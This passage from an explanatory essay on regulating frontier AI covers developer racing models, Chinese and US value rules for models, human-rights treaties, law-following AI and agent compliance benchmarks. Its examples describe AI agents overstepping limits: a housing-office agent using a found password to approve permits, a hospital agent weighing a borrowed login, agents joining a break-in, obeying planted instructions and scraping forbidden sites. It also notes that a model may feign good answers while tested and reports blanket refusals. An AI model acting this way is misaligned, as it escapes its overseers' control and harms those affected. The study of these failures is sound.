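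New techniques still reduce the risk if companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, because those companies can't respond by going faster. The techniques may therefore help most when companies are careless. If companies are somewhat careful, small improvements can be useless, and only large ones reliably reduce the risk.

The same effect can occur in the invented example. Suppose an expected penalty of 10 keeps both developers careful, and a new technique then halves the risk, from 5% to 2.5% if both are careful and from 30% to 15% if either is hasty. Being hasty while the rival is careful is now worth 85 minus the penalty, or 75, while mutual care is worth only 68.25. Both developers become hasty, and the risk rises from 5% to 15%. If they had been hasty from the start, the technique would have cut the risk from 30% to 15%.

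Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder effect. He models three companies during the transition from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into more capable models. It gets the full benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody sped up, but the companies speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66%. When safety research improves by more than 25%, racing cancels up to 34% of the gain.

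A common limit on research has a much larger effect in Gan's model. It lengthens the transition from 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk from 75% to 6%. The starting figure of 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk starts at 25%, the common limit reduces it to about 4%.

These results depend on an extreme policy. Under the common limit, companies nearly halt research into more capable models, spending only 0.06% of their computing power on it. If the limit can delay the transition by at most 12 months, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%. The model gives a reason to coordinate, but it doesn't show that the modest delays governments might accept would remove most of the danger.

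### What the developers said in 2026

Developers described competitive pressure several times in 2026. In January, Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, as Common Dreams reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that American competitive pressure could never justify recklessness. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, said that even worried developers were afraid to slow down because others could overtake them.

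In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. He considers voluntary measures insufficient and, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), sees law as the only way to make compliance widespread. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also thinks one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. In the invented example, one hasty developer is likewise enough to raise the risk to 30%.

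These people know the pressure first-hand, but they also have motives for talking about it. A company can excuse its own speed by blaming competition, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Actions that companies take to their own disadvantage are better evidence.

Competition evidently doesn't rule out all restraint. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and used the time to improve security and alignment. Dozens of engineers moved to safety-related work, though smaller research projects continued.

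However, Anthropic was prepared to do less alone than it asked of everyone. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. The company may want to test the idea on a small scale first, but we would expect a gap like this if the second premise is true.

### Developers have their own reasons to avoid disaster

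*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliability can push developers to make their systems safer. Customers prefer products that work, and a developer whose AI escapes control may be ruined along with everyone else.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives some support for this. In its model, several firms build products on one company's language model. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the language model may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Customers can often see the harms that Tsoy discusses, which include toxic output and misinformation. They cannot easily see that a model might one day escape its developer's control,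 so they are less likely to reward a company for preventing it.

Fear of a shared catastrophe may not be enough either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a catastrophe harms every player equally whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect any player's decision, however severe it would be. In the invented example, this holds when a developer's rival is hasty, because the risk is then 30% whether or not the developer is careful. If the rival is careful, the developer's own haste raises the risk from 5% to 30%, so the catastrophe does affect its decision.

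In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether two firms race depends on the level of danger. If the risk is low compared with the profits from speed, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep to a safe pace. At high risk, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. Self-interest can therefore produce restraint without any law if the danger is high and the firms know it.

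People under pressure may not behave like the firms in that model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, even though they personally bore the risk. The game was simplified, and company boards may act differently from its players.

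In a historical parallel, steam-age industrialists argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, as Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s, even though explosions presumably hurt the owners' businesses too.

The objection therefore narrows the second premise but doesn't refute it. Companies have good reasons to prevent failures that customers would notice. They have the least incentive to prevent rare failures that harm everyone, such as loss of control, especially when they disagree about the danger or expect rivals to take the same risk anyway.

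### States may not be in a race

Governments may rank the outcomes differently from companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the standard view that competition between states is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, even without any agreement, because racing increases several risks, its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race.

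That would make coordination easier, because a state would give up little by joining. But governments act on what they believe, and some talk as if they were in a race. According to InfoCom, President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

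Public statements are weak evidence of what governments privately believe, and we can learn little about Beijing's view from American ones. The second premise doesn't depend on what governments believe, because companies in one country can compete hard enough to neglect safety even if no government wants a race. National law can regulate those companies.

### Slowing the careful may help the careless

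Rules that bind only some developers are a more serious problem, because they can leave the risk unchanged or even raise it. Suppose a country imposes an expected penalty of 21 on one of the two invented developers, while the other works abroad and stays hasty. The regulated developer becomes careful and loses the race, so the risk is still 30%. If the careful developer had been far enough ahead to win, slowing it down could raise the risk from 5% to 30%.

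Gan's model gives a less bleak result. When one of three companies slows to the pace that a common limit would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a limit on all three would bring. But Gan assumes that all three companies are equally careful at any given speed. If the most careful company were the one that slowed down, its restraint would achieve less and might do harm.

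Amodei accepts part of the objection. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as rejecting a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that his answer is to combine domestic rules with strong export controls. If China can't buy advanced chips or use foreign data centres remotely, American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

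In the Armstrong model, when everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity. Export controls may therefore increase precautions by widening the lead. But if they also make each side more afraid of the other's victory, enmity rises too, which can cancel the increase.

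## Laws and declarations that say which values AI must follow

The third premise of the case for regulation is that law can state requirements that would improve alignment or preserve control if developers met them. The most direct way is to name the values that an AI system's answers must reflect. China does this for AI services offered to the public, and the US government for the models it buys. Several international bodies have agreed on values based on human rights.

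### China's core socialist values

In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI services to uphold the "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list has twelve of these, including democracy, equality, patriotism and integrity.

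The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They would therefore not cover a prototype for internal use, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

A requirement to "uphold" values is too vague to test, so a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, makes it specific. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (CSET, 2026). The "T" means that the standard is recommended, but officials can use it when they review the filings that providers must make. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to draft it.

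The standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them count as violations of the core socialist values:

- inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or harming the country's image
- inciting separatism or undermining social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
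- any other content that Chinese law prohibits.

The remaining 23 cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard thus turns a list of positive values into a list of forbidden content, so a model could pass without ever speaking in favour of equality.

The main tests have these minimum samples and pass marks:

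| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
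| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss them without producing forbidden content.

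The 90% pass mark applies to the answers as a whole. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of the risks that concern socialist values or discrimination, so a model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about terrorism, lose about 2.5 percentage points, and still pass. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If the questions used for training resemble those in the test, the score may rise more than the model's behaviour improves.

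The translators at CSET doubt whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Whether the Chinese rules change answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They repeated the questions many times because a model's answers vary. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3%.

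These figures don't isolate the effect of the law. Chinese models learn partly from a censored Chinese internet, so they might avoid some subjects even if no rule applied to AI. Pan and Xu therefore also asked their questions in English, where the training data should be more varied. The Chinese models still refused more often, which suggests that developers' deliberate choices matter more than the data. Those developers were subject to the Interim Measures, but also to older censorship laws, and they may have been more cautious than any of these rules required.

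The models are old, and Pan and Xu measured censorship rather than compliance with the national standard. Still, the gap between 36% and 3% is large. It is good evidence that a government can change what models say on subjects it cares about, but much weaker evidence about how the same models act when they have tools and a task.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs federal agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity,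 equity and inclusion).

Contracts with agencies must include the two principles, but companies can sell any model they like to other customers. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

The order's main example of bias is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Tests can detect factual errors like these. Neutrality is harder to test because people disagree about which positions are neutral, and the order takes a side by calling DEI a dogma. The order also lets developers build partisan judgments into a model's answers if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, so the principle is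 partly a disclosure rule.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, published *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* in December 2025. In it, OMB tells agencies to request four things that vendors must supply: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. In one method, a tester uses paired prompts, such as asking for the best arguments for a tax cut and then for a tax rise, and compares the quality of the answers.

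The guidance sets no pass mark. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that vendors are evaluating their own AI systems. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), she points out that OMB's earlier guidance on buying AI required independent evaluation, while the new memo doesn't mention it. Agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", yet most leading developers already had contracts. Her example is xAI's model Grok, which the government kept using after her group and others documented answers that repeated conspiracy theories and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll.

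Hickok also argues that a language model has no mechanism for establishing facts. This doesn't rule out testing, because an assessor can compare the model's answers with known facts. Her point about self-assessment is stronger, because a vendor that chooses both the test and the acceptable score is unlikely to report a failure.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed making the duty stricter. Its March 2026 draft of a standard contract clause required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI followed the principles. The June draft removed that qualification, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, so contractors would have to ensure that it did. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026)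 notes that the duty covers monitoring a model as well as developing it. Without a defined threshold, contractors would struggle to tell whether they had complied.

### Texts based on human rights

International bodies base their texts on human rights, which most states have already accepted in some form. The three main texts set out broader values than the Chinese and American rules do, and contain no question banks.

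| Text | Values | Who is bound | How a value becomes a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies | Nobody, in law; member states report on their progress | Governments can use UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, a questionnaire about a planned system. |
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Human rights, democratic values, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability | Nobody, in law; governments that adhere make a political commitment | The principles contain no test, and governments and companies choose their own. |
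| Council of Europe's Framework Convention (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States and the EU, if they ratify it and once it is in force | Parties assess risks and effects, and can use a method called HUDERIA. |

Assessors using HUDERIA consider how serious a possible violation of rights would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. They examine a system in the setting where people will use it, so they can include questions that a bank of prompts leaves out, such as who can switch the system off. However, the result depends on the assessor's judgment, and two assessors may disagree.

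The convention is the only one of the three that could become binding, but it is not in force. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2026). In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

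Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a good reputation by signing and can put off changing their laws. Signing still has some legal effect, since a signatory must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Even in force, the convention would leave governments a wide choice in how they apply it to private companies. Article 3, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* explains that for other companies, a party can apply the convention's rules directly or take alternative measures. Norway has chosen to apply the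 rules directly, Ukraine has chosen alternative measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. An AI developer's duties would therefore depend on where it operates, and a developer in a country that never ratified the convention would have no duties under it.

### Whose values?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, considers how to choose among such lists. Reasonable people hold different moral beliefs and will continue to. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, so that no group simply imposes its views on the rest, rather than to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines.

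He discusses three ways to do this. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, because religious and secular traditions can each defend them in their own terms. Another is to ask which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. He thinks they might insist that AI be safe and remain under human control, since nobody would want to risk being harmed by it. The third is to combine people's actual opinions through voting or public discussion.

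The human rights texts come closest to the first method. UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, so broad agreement on a text is possible. The United States was not a member at the time and rejoined in 2023. But states agree less when someone has to judge whether a particular AI answer is acceptable. China accepted a text that protects freedom of expression, but its own standard treats harm to the country's image as a violation.

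Human rights also leave many ordinary questions open, such as whether a man should charge his brother interest on a loan. Many Muslims believe that God forbids interest, many economists would think a modest rate sensible, and others would say that nobody should profit from family. An AI model asked for advice could describe all three views, but an AI agent that manages the loan has to set a rate, even if it is zero.

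Gabriel's test raises a problem for both national lists. China's leaders chose the core socialist values without letting citizens vote on them or campaign against them. The American order is easier to justify because it comes from an elected president and covers only what the government buys. But a successor could replace "neutrality" with something else in a day, so developers might have to retrain a model, or at least change its instructions, whenever a new president takes office.

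### An agent that gives every approved answer

Agreement on which values AI should follow would not guarantee control over it. Suppose a city housing office gives an AI agent 400 permit applications to process by Friday. The agent is allowed to read the files and draft decisions, but a human official has to approve them. On Thursday night, with 90 files left, the agent finds the official's password in a shared folder, logs in as her and approves the rest. Its letters are polite, accurate and politically neutral, and every decision is the one she would have made.

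This agent might pass all the tests described above. Its letters contain none of the 31 forbidden kinds of content, and it treats landlords and tenants alike in a prompt-pair test. It correctly answers no when asked whether a clerk may use a superior's password without permission. A human rights assessment might have warned the office not to leave passwords in shared folders, but assessors who examine a plan don't see what the agent does on Thursday night.

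A model can identify the right answer and still act differently, as at least one agent did in the Hugging Face attack. One possible reason is that training rewards answers and finished tasks separately. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may widen the gap between answers and actions, because a list of delicate political questions closely resembles a test.

Tests of real models provide some evidence that a model can give approved answers and still act unsafely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek models in 2025. Agents based on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models had to satisfy China's rules on values when the company offered them to the public. The Center belongs to a government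 that competes with China, and it tested versions that anyone could download, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. An agent that obeys a planted instruction also fails differently from one that borrows a password, but a check on political content would not detect either failure.

A legislature could add respect for the limits of one's authority to the list of values that AI must follow. That would be an improvement, provided that testers judge the agent by its actions. They would have to give it a real task, a deadline and a password that it shouldn't use, and see whether it uses the password.

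The pass mark would also have to change. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive answers, because a filter or a reader may catch them, but an agent that misused a password in 10% of its tasks would be useless. If an agent's true rate of violations is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 violations over a million tasks, even if the agent behaves at work as it did in the test.

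### Values as the last protection

The case for value alignment looks stronger if we assume that control will sometimes fail, which is why Druzin and colleagues treat alignment as a failsafe. Controls can fail because the people who design them make mistakes. Once an agent has escaped its limits, only its own tendencies restrain it, so it matters a great deal whether those include a reluctance to hurt anyone.

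The agents that refused to join the Hugging Face attack give this argument some support, but the attack went ahead without them. Good values can be a last protection only if they are extremely reliable. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99% chance of refusing, about 12 would still take part, and the chance that all of them refused would be less than one in 100,000. Agents that run on the same model are not independent, so they may all refuse or all take part.

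Testing an AI model's answers can reveal little about whether its values would hold if human controls failed. A model that recommends violence when asked is a poor candidate for trust, but good answers are much less informative. The test takes place while the controls are working, and a capable system with a harmful goal would have a reason to give the approved answers until they are gone.

Testing whether a model harms its country's image or favours DEI also does almost nothing to show whether it would hurt people after escaping control. If it did escape, any political doctrines its government had built into it might become very hard to correct, which is a reason to keep the list of built-in values short.

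Honesty most deserves a place on that list because it helps people regain control as well as live with losing it. If the housing official asks who approved the last 90 permits and the agent answers truthfully, she can change her password and undo the decisions. The American principle of truth-seeking arguably covers her question, since it concerns a fact. But accuracy tests usually consist of questions about history or science, which give a model no reason to lie. To find out whether an agent would tell her the truth, a tester would have to give it a reason to lie and then question it about its own conduct.

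## Training AI to follow laws and treaties

A government that wants a short list of values for AI could start with the laws it already has. Most countries ban fraud, theft and breaking into computers, and their courts have long experience deciding what those bans cover. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes building AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The proposal is meant for future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

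They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that serves its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A henchman may still obey most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police. Perfect intent alignment would not prevent this, because an agent that does exactly what its principal intends will break the law if the principal wants it to.

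### A deadline and a borrowed login

Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to send 200 insurance claims by midnight. Twelve of them need test results from a separate clinic's database. The agent has no account there, but it finds a nurse's login in an old email, and the login still works. Missing the deadline will cost the hospital $50,000.

A henchman compares the costs. If the fine for the intrusion is $200,000 and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is only $10,000, so the henchman uses the login. A law-following agent treats the ban on unauthorised access as binding, whatever the fine. It sends the 188 complete claims, asks the clinic for the missing results and tells its supervisor that twelve claims may be late.

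The supervisor might answer, "Use the login. I'll take the blame." The agent should still refuse, because the database belongs to the clinic and the supervisor can't give permission on the clinic's behalf. If the hospital owned the database, the supervisor might be able to authorise access, and the same act could be lawful. A law-following agent therefore has to work out who can authorise an act, as well as what its principal wants.

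The law may also be unclear. Suppose a contract lets the hospital's "staff" see the clinic's records of shared patients, and nobody has decided whether an AI agent counts as staff. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may run, but they accept that it should perhaps sometimes take an action that may be illegal. They also expect future agents to look up the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. In the hospital's case, the agent should probably ask the clinic, since a late claim does limited harm. But an agent that stopped work at every slight legal doubt would be of little use to the hospital.

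O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws should bind AI agents, but they give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Breaking into a clinic's database would be a crime in most countries.

Many crimes require intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent can have either. One way round this is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, a test that the Institute for Law & AI calls the "Fictive Approach". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already contain something similar. As Kolt and colleagues point out, both refer to conduct by a frontier model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

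### Making obedience a condition of deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give AI agents duties but no rights, and to require developers to build agents that fulfil those duties. People who build or use agents that would break the law for their users could face fines and lawsuits. Anyone who wanted to deploy an agent for high-stakes work would first have to show that it follows the law. Technical measures might also keep lawbreaking agents off large computing systems.

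They think the case for advance approval is strongest in government. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages deters them less than it deters companies. Human staff also provide a safeguard that automation could remove. In one of the article's scenarios, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers might refuse the order, but AI henchmen would carry it out.

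A test for advance approval would have to judge the agent by its actions, as in the housing office example. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes a benchmark that examines the record of an agent's steps when finishing the task conflicts with the rules.

### Three uses of law in alignment

Kolt and colleagues describe three directions for research on legal alignment:

- **Legal rules:** researchers design AI systems to comply with the content of laws that legitimate institutions have made. Law-following AI belongs here.
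- **Legal interpretation:** researchers adapt the methods that judges use to apply general rules to new cases. These could help a system apply a vague principle in a developer's own policy, such as "uphold fairness".
- **Legal concepts and institutions:** researchers use legal structures as a blueprint for reliability, trust and cooperation. Agency law, for example, governs what someone may do on another's behalf, when they should ask for clarification and when they may pass a task to somebody else.

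Agency law is relevant to the Hugging Face attack, where one agent hesitated until another posted "GO". An agent trained on the principles of agency law would have asked whether the other agent had authority to give permission. Kolt and colleagues think current systems can't yet make the complex moral judgments that some legal reasoning requires, but this question is much simpler.

### Treaties that guide AI agents

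States could use the same idea to make promises to each other. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that they write treaties for their own AI agents to follow. In outline, the proposal works like this:

1. States agree on a text that limits what their agents may do. It might forbid cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure.
2. Each state designs its agents to follow instructions except where doing so would breach the treaty.
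3. An agent that receives an order checks both the goal and the means against the text, and refuses whatever would be a breach.
4. If the text is unclear, the agent applies the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The states could also write special rules of interpretation or set up a tribunal to settle disputes.
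5. If an agent breaches the treaty anyway, the state that deployed it is responsible, as it would be for the acts of its officials.

Under this proposal, the treaty binds the states, and the agents are designed to follow its text. The agents have no legal duties of their own, unlike in law-following AI.

Training AI to follow laws and treaties is attractive mainly because it could help states trust each other's promises. Cullen O'Keefe argued in an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3*, that agents willing to break the law would make agreements less credible. Two leading countries might want to stop racing and share the profits from AI, but each would worry that the other's agents would help it cheat later. Inspectors could reduce that worry, but states dislike inspections that might expose their secrets. An agent that refused to help its own country cheat would enforce part of the agreement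 from inside that country.

However, each state would still have to verify that its rival's agents follow the treaty and that the rival has no other agents. A government could show inspectors its obedient agents and give the forbidden work to agents that don't follow the treaty, or to human hackers. The proposal also doesn't address agents that private companies deploy, so it wouldn't have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

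### Legitimate laws and bad laws

The case for using law to keep AI under control depends on four claims:

1. Law is public and legitimate.
2. AI models can interpret it.
3. Training can make them obey it under pressure.
4. Obedience prevents the acts through which people would lose control.

The first claim is strongest in a democracy, where citizens can vote for the legislature, comment on proposed regulations and challenge decisions in court, and where judges usually have to give reasons for their rulings. People who disagree about whether an act is moral can often still agree on how to find out whether it is legal.

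A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early post on the idea, asked what law adds, since an AI that follows human preferences would already do what an obviously good law requires. That may be true of an AI that considers everyone's preferences, but a commercial agent works mainly for its customer. In the example, the law protects the clinic's patients even though they have no say in the hospital's instructions.

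A stronger objection is that some laws are bad. Some governments make it a crime to criticise them, and an AI police agent that strictly enforced such a law could be worse than a human officer who sometimes chose not to. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law can permit immoral acts and even require them.

The danger is smaller if the law only limits what an agent may do. A duty to refuse illegal orders doesn't imply a duty to carry out every legal one, so developers could also train the police agent to refuse to hunt critics even when the law allows it. But a government that controlled the training could forbid that refusal. The proposal therefore protects well against an official who breaks the law, but offers little protection against a government that can write whatever laws it likes.

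### Gaps and borders

Earlier legal scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. Models can also search for recent cases, so a developer doesn't need to retrain a model each time the law changes.

Knowing whether a statute applies is harder than reading it. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might govern an agent, including where it operates, where its servers are and where its developer or user is located. The people it affects may live in yet another place.

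If one country bans an act that another merely permits, the agent can obey both countries' laws by not doing it. But suppose the clinic is abroad, its country forbids it to export medical records, and the hospital's country requires those records with every claim. The agent then can't file the twelve claims without breaking one country's law, though it could hold them back and ask a human what to do. Conflicts like this are a serious problem for business regulation, but they matter less for the core of criminal law, because few countries require acts such as hacking a hospital.

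Gaps in the law are harder to handle. Courts fill them case by case, often years after the event, while an agent may have to decide in seconds. An agent can refer a few hard questions to a human, but if it finds thousands a day, the human will either approve its proposed answers without reading them or delay the work the agent was supposed to speed up.

### Whether agents obey

Experiments show that existing agents don't always obey laws they are able to read. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to "scrape" the front pages of popular websites, meaning to collect their contents automatically. Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited this in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what they may open. Given only the basic instruction, five of the six agents scraped nearly all the prohibited sites. The sixth, Grok, refrained from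 scraping 11% of them.

When the prompt included links to the rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service in 83% of cases and robots.txt in all of them, but it refrained from scraping only 14% of the time. When the researchers pasted the full text of the rules into the prompt, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini each refrained from scraping more than 70% of the prohibited sites, while Alibaba's Qwen still scraped 97% of them.

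To catch agents that refuse everything, the researchers also tested them on 269 sites that did not prohibit scraping. They gave similar tasks to 180 people. The last column below subtracts the second percentage from the first, so a higher number means a better ability to tell the two kinds of site apart.

| Who decided, and what the prompt added | Held back at prohibited sites | Held back at other sites | Difference |
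|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reminder to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 points |
| Claude, full text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 points |
| Claude, instruction to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 points |
| People, nothing | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 points |
| People, full text and a strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 points |

Claude refused almost everything once the user mentioned ignoring the rules, so its 99.7% figure doesn't show near-perfect obedience. When told the same thing, Grok held back at fewer than 1% of the prohibited sites. When given the full text, Claude distinguished prohibited sites from others far better than people did.

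Many violations seem to have come from legal mistakes. The agents gave a reason for 535 of 1,260 sampled violations. In about 70% of those 535, they said that robots.txt allowed scraping, ignoring the terms of service, and in another 18.5% they misread the terms as permission. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour. Breaking a website's terms is also a minor wrong, usually a breach of contract, so the low scores don't show that the same agents would commit a serious crime.

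Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, made the lawful choice easy. Agents running on 11 models chose a picture for a web page, a T-shirt or a slide deck from 200 similar photographs. Half of these were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and a short file attached to each picture told the agent which was which. The results range across all the models and all three tasks:

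| Instruction | Agents that chose a copyrighted picture | People who did |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38–50% | 33–40% |
| Respect copyright | 10–25% | 0–7% |
| Hurry | 40–55% | 33–39% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 20–67% | 46–50% |

Under the neutral instruction, the worst models did no better than chance, since an agent that picked a picture at random would choose a copyrighted one half the time. In about 45% of the violations that Hui and colleagues examined closely, the agent never opened the attached file. Time pressure alone raised each model's violation rate by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Compared with the neutral instruction, telling the agents not to worry about licences reduced violations by all seven proprietary models and increased them for all four open-weight ones.

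Some agents did read the copyright notice and used the picture anyway, reasoning that the user must have bought the rights because the file was in the project folder. The hospital's agent would make the same mistake if it assumed it was allowed to use a login because the login worked.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a wider test, found similar problems when it gave seven models harmless-looking requests in six areas of EU law. The best model complied with the law in about 55% of runs and the worst in about 38%. The models were older, some were small, and the test didn't include tasks with several steps.

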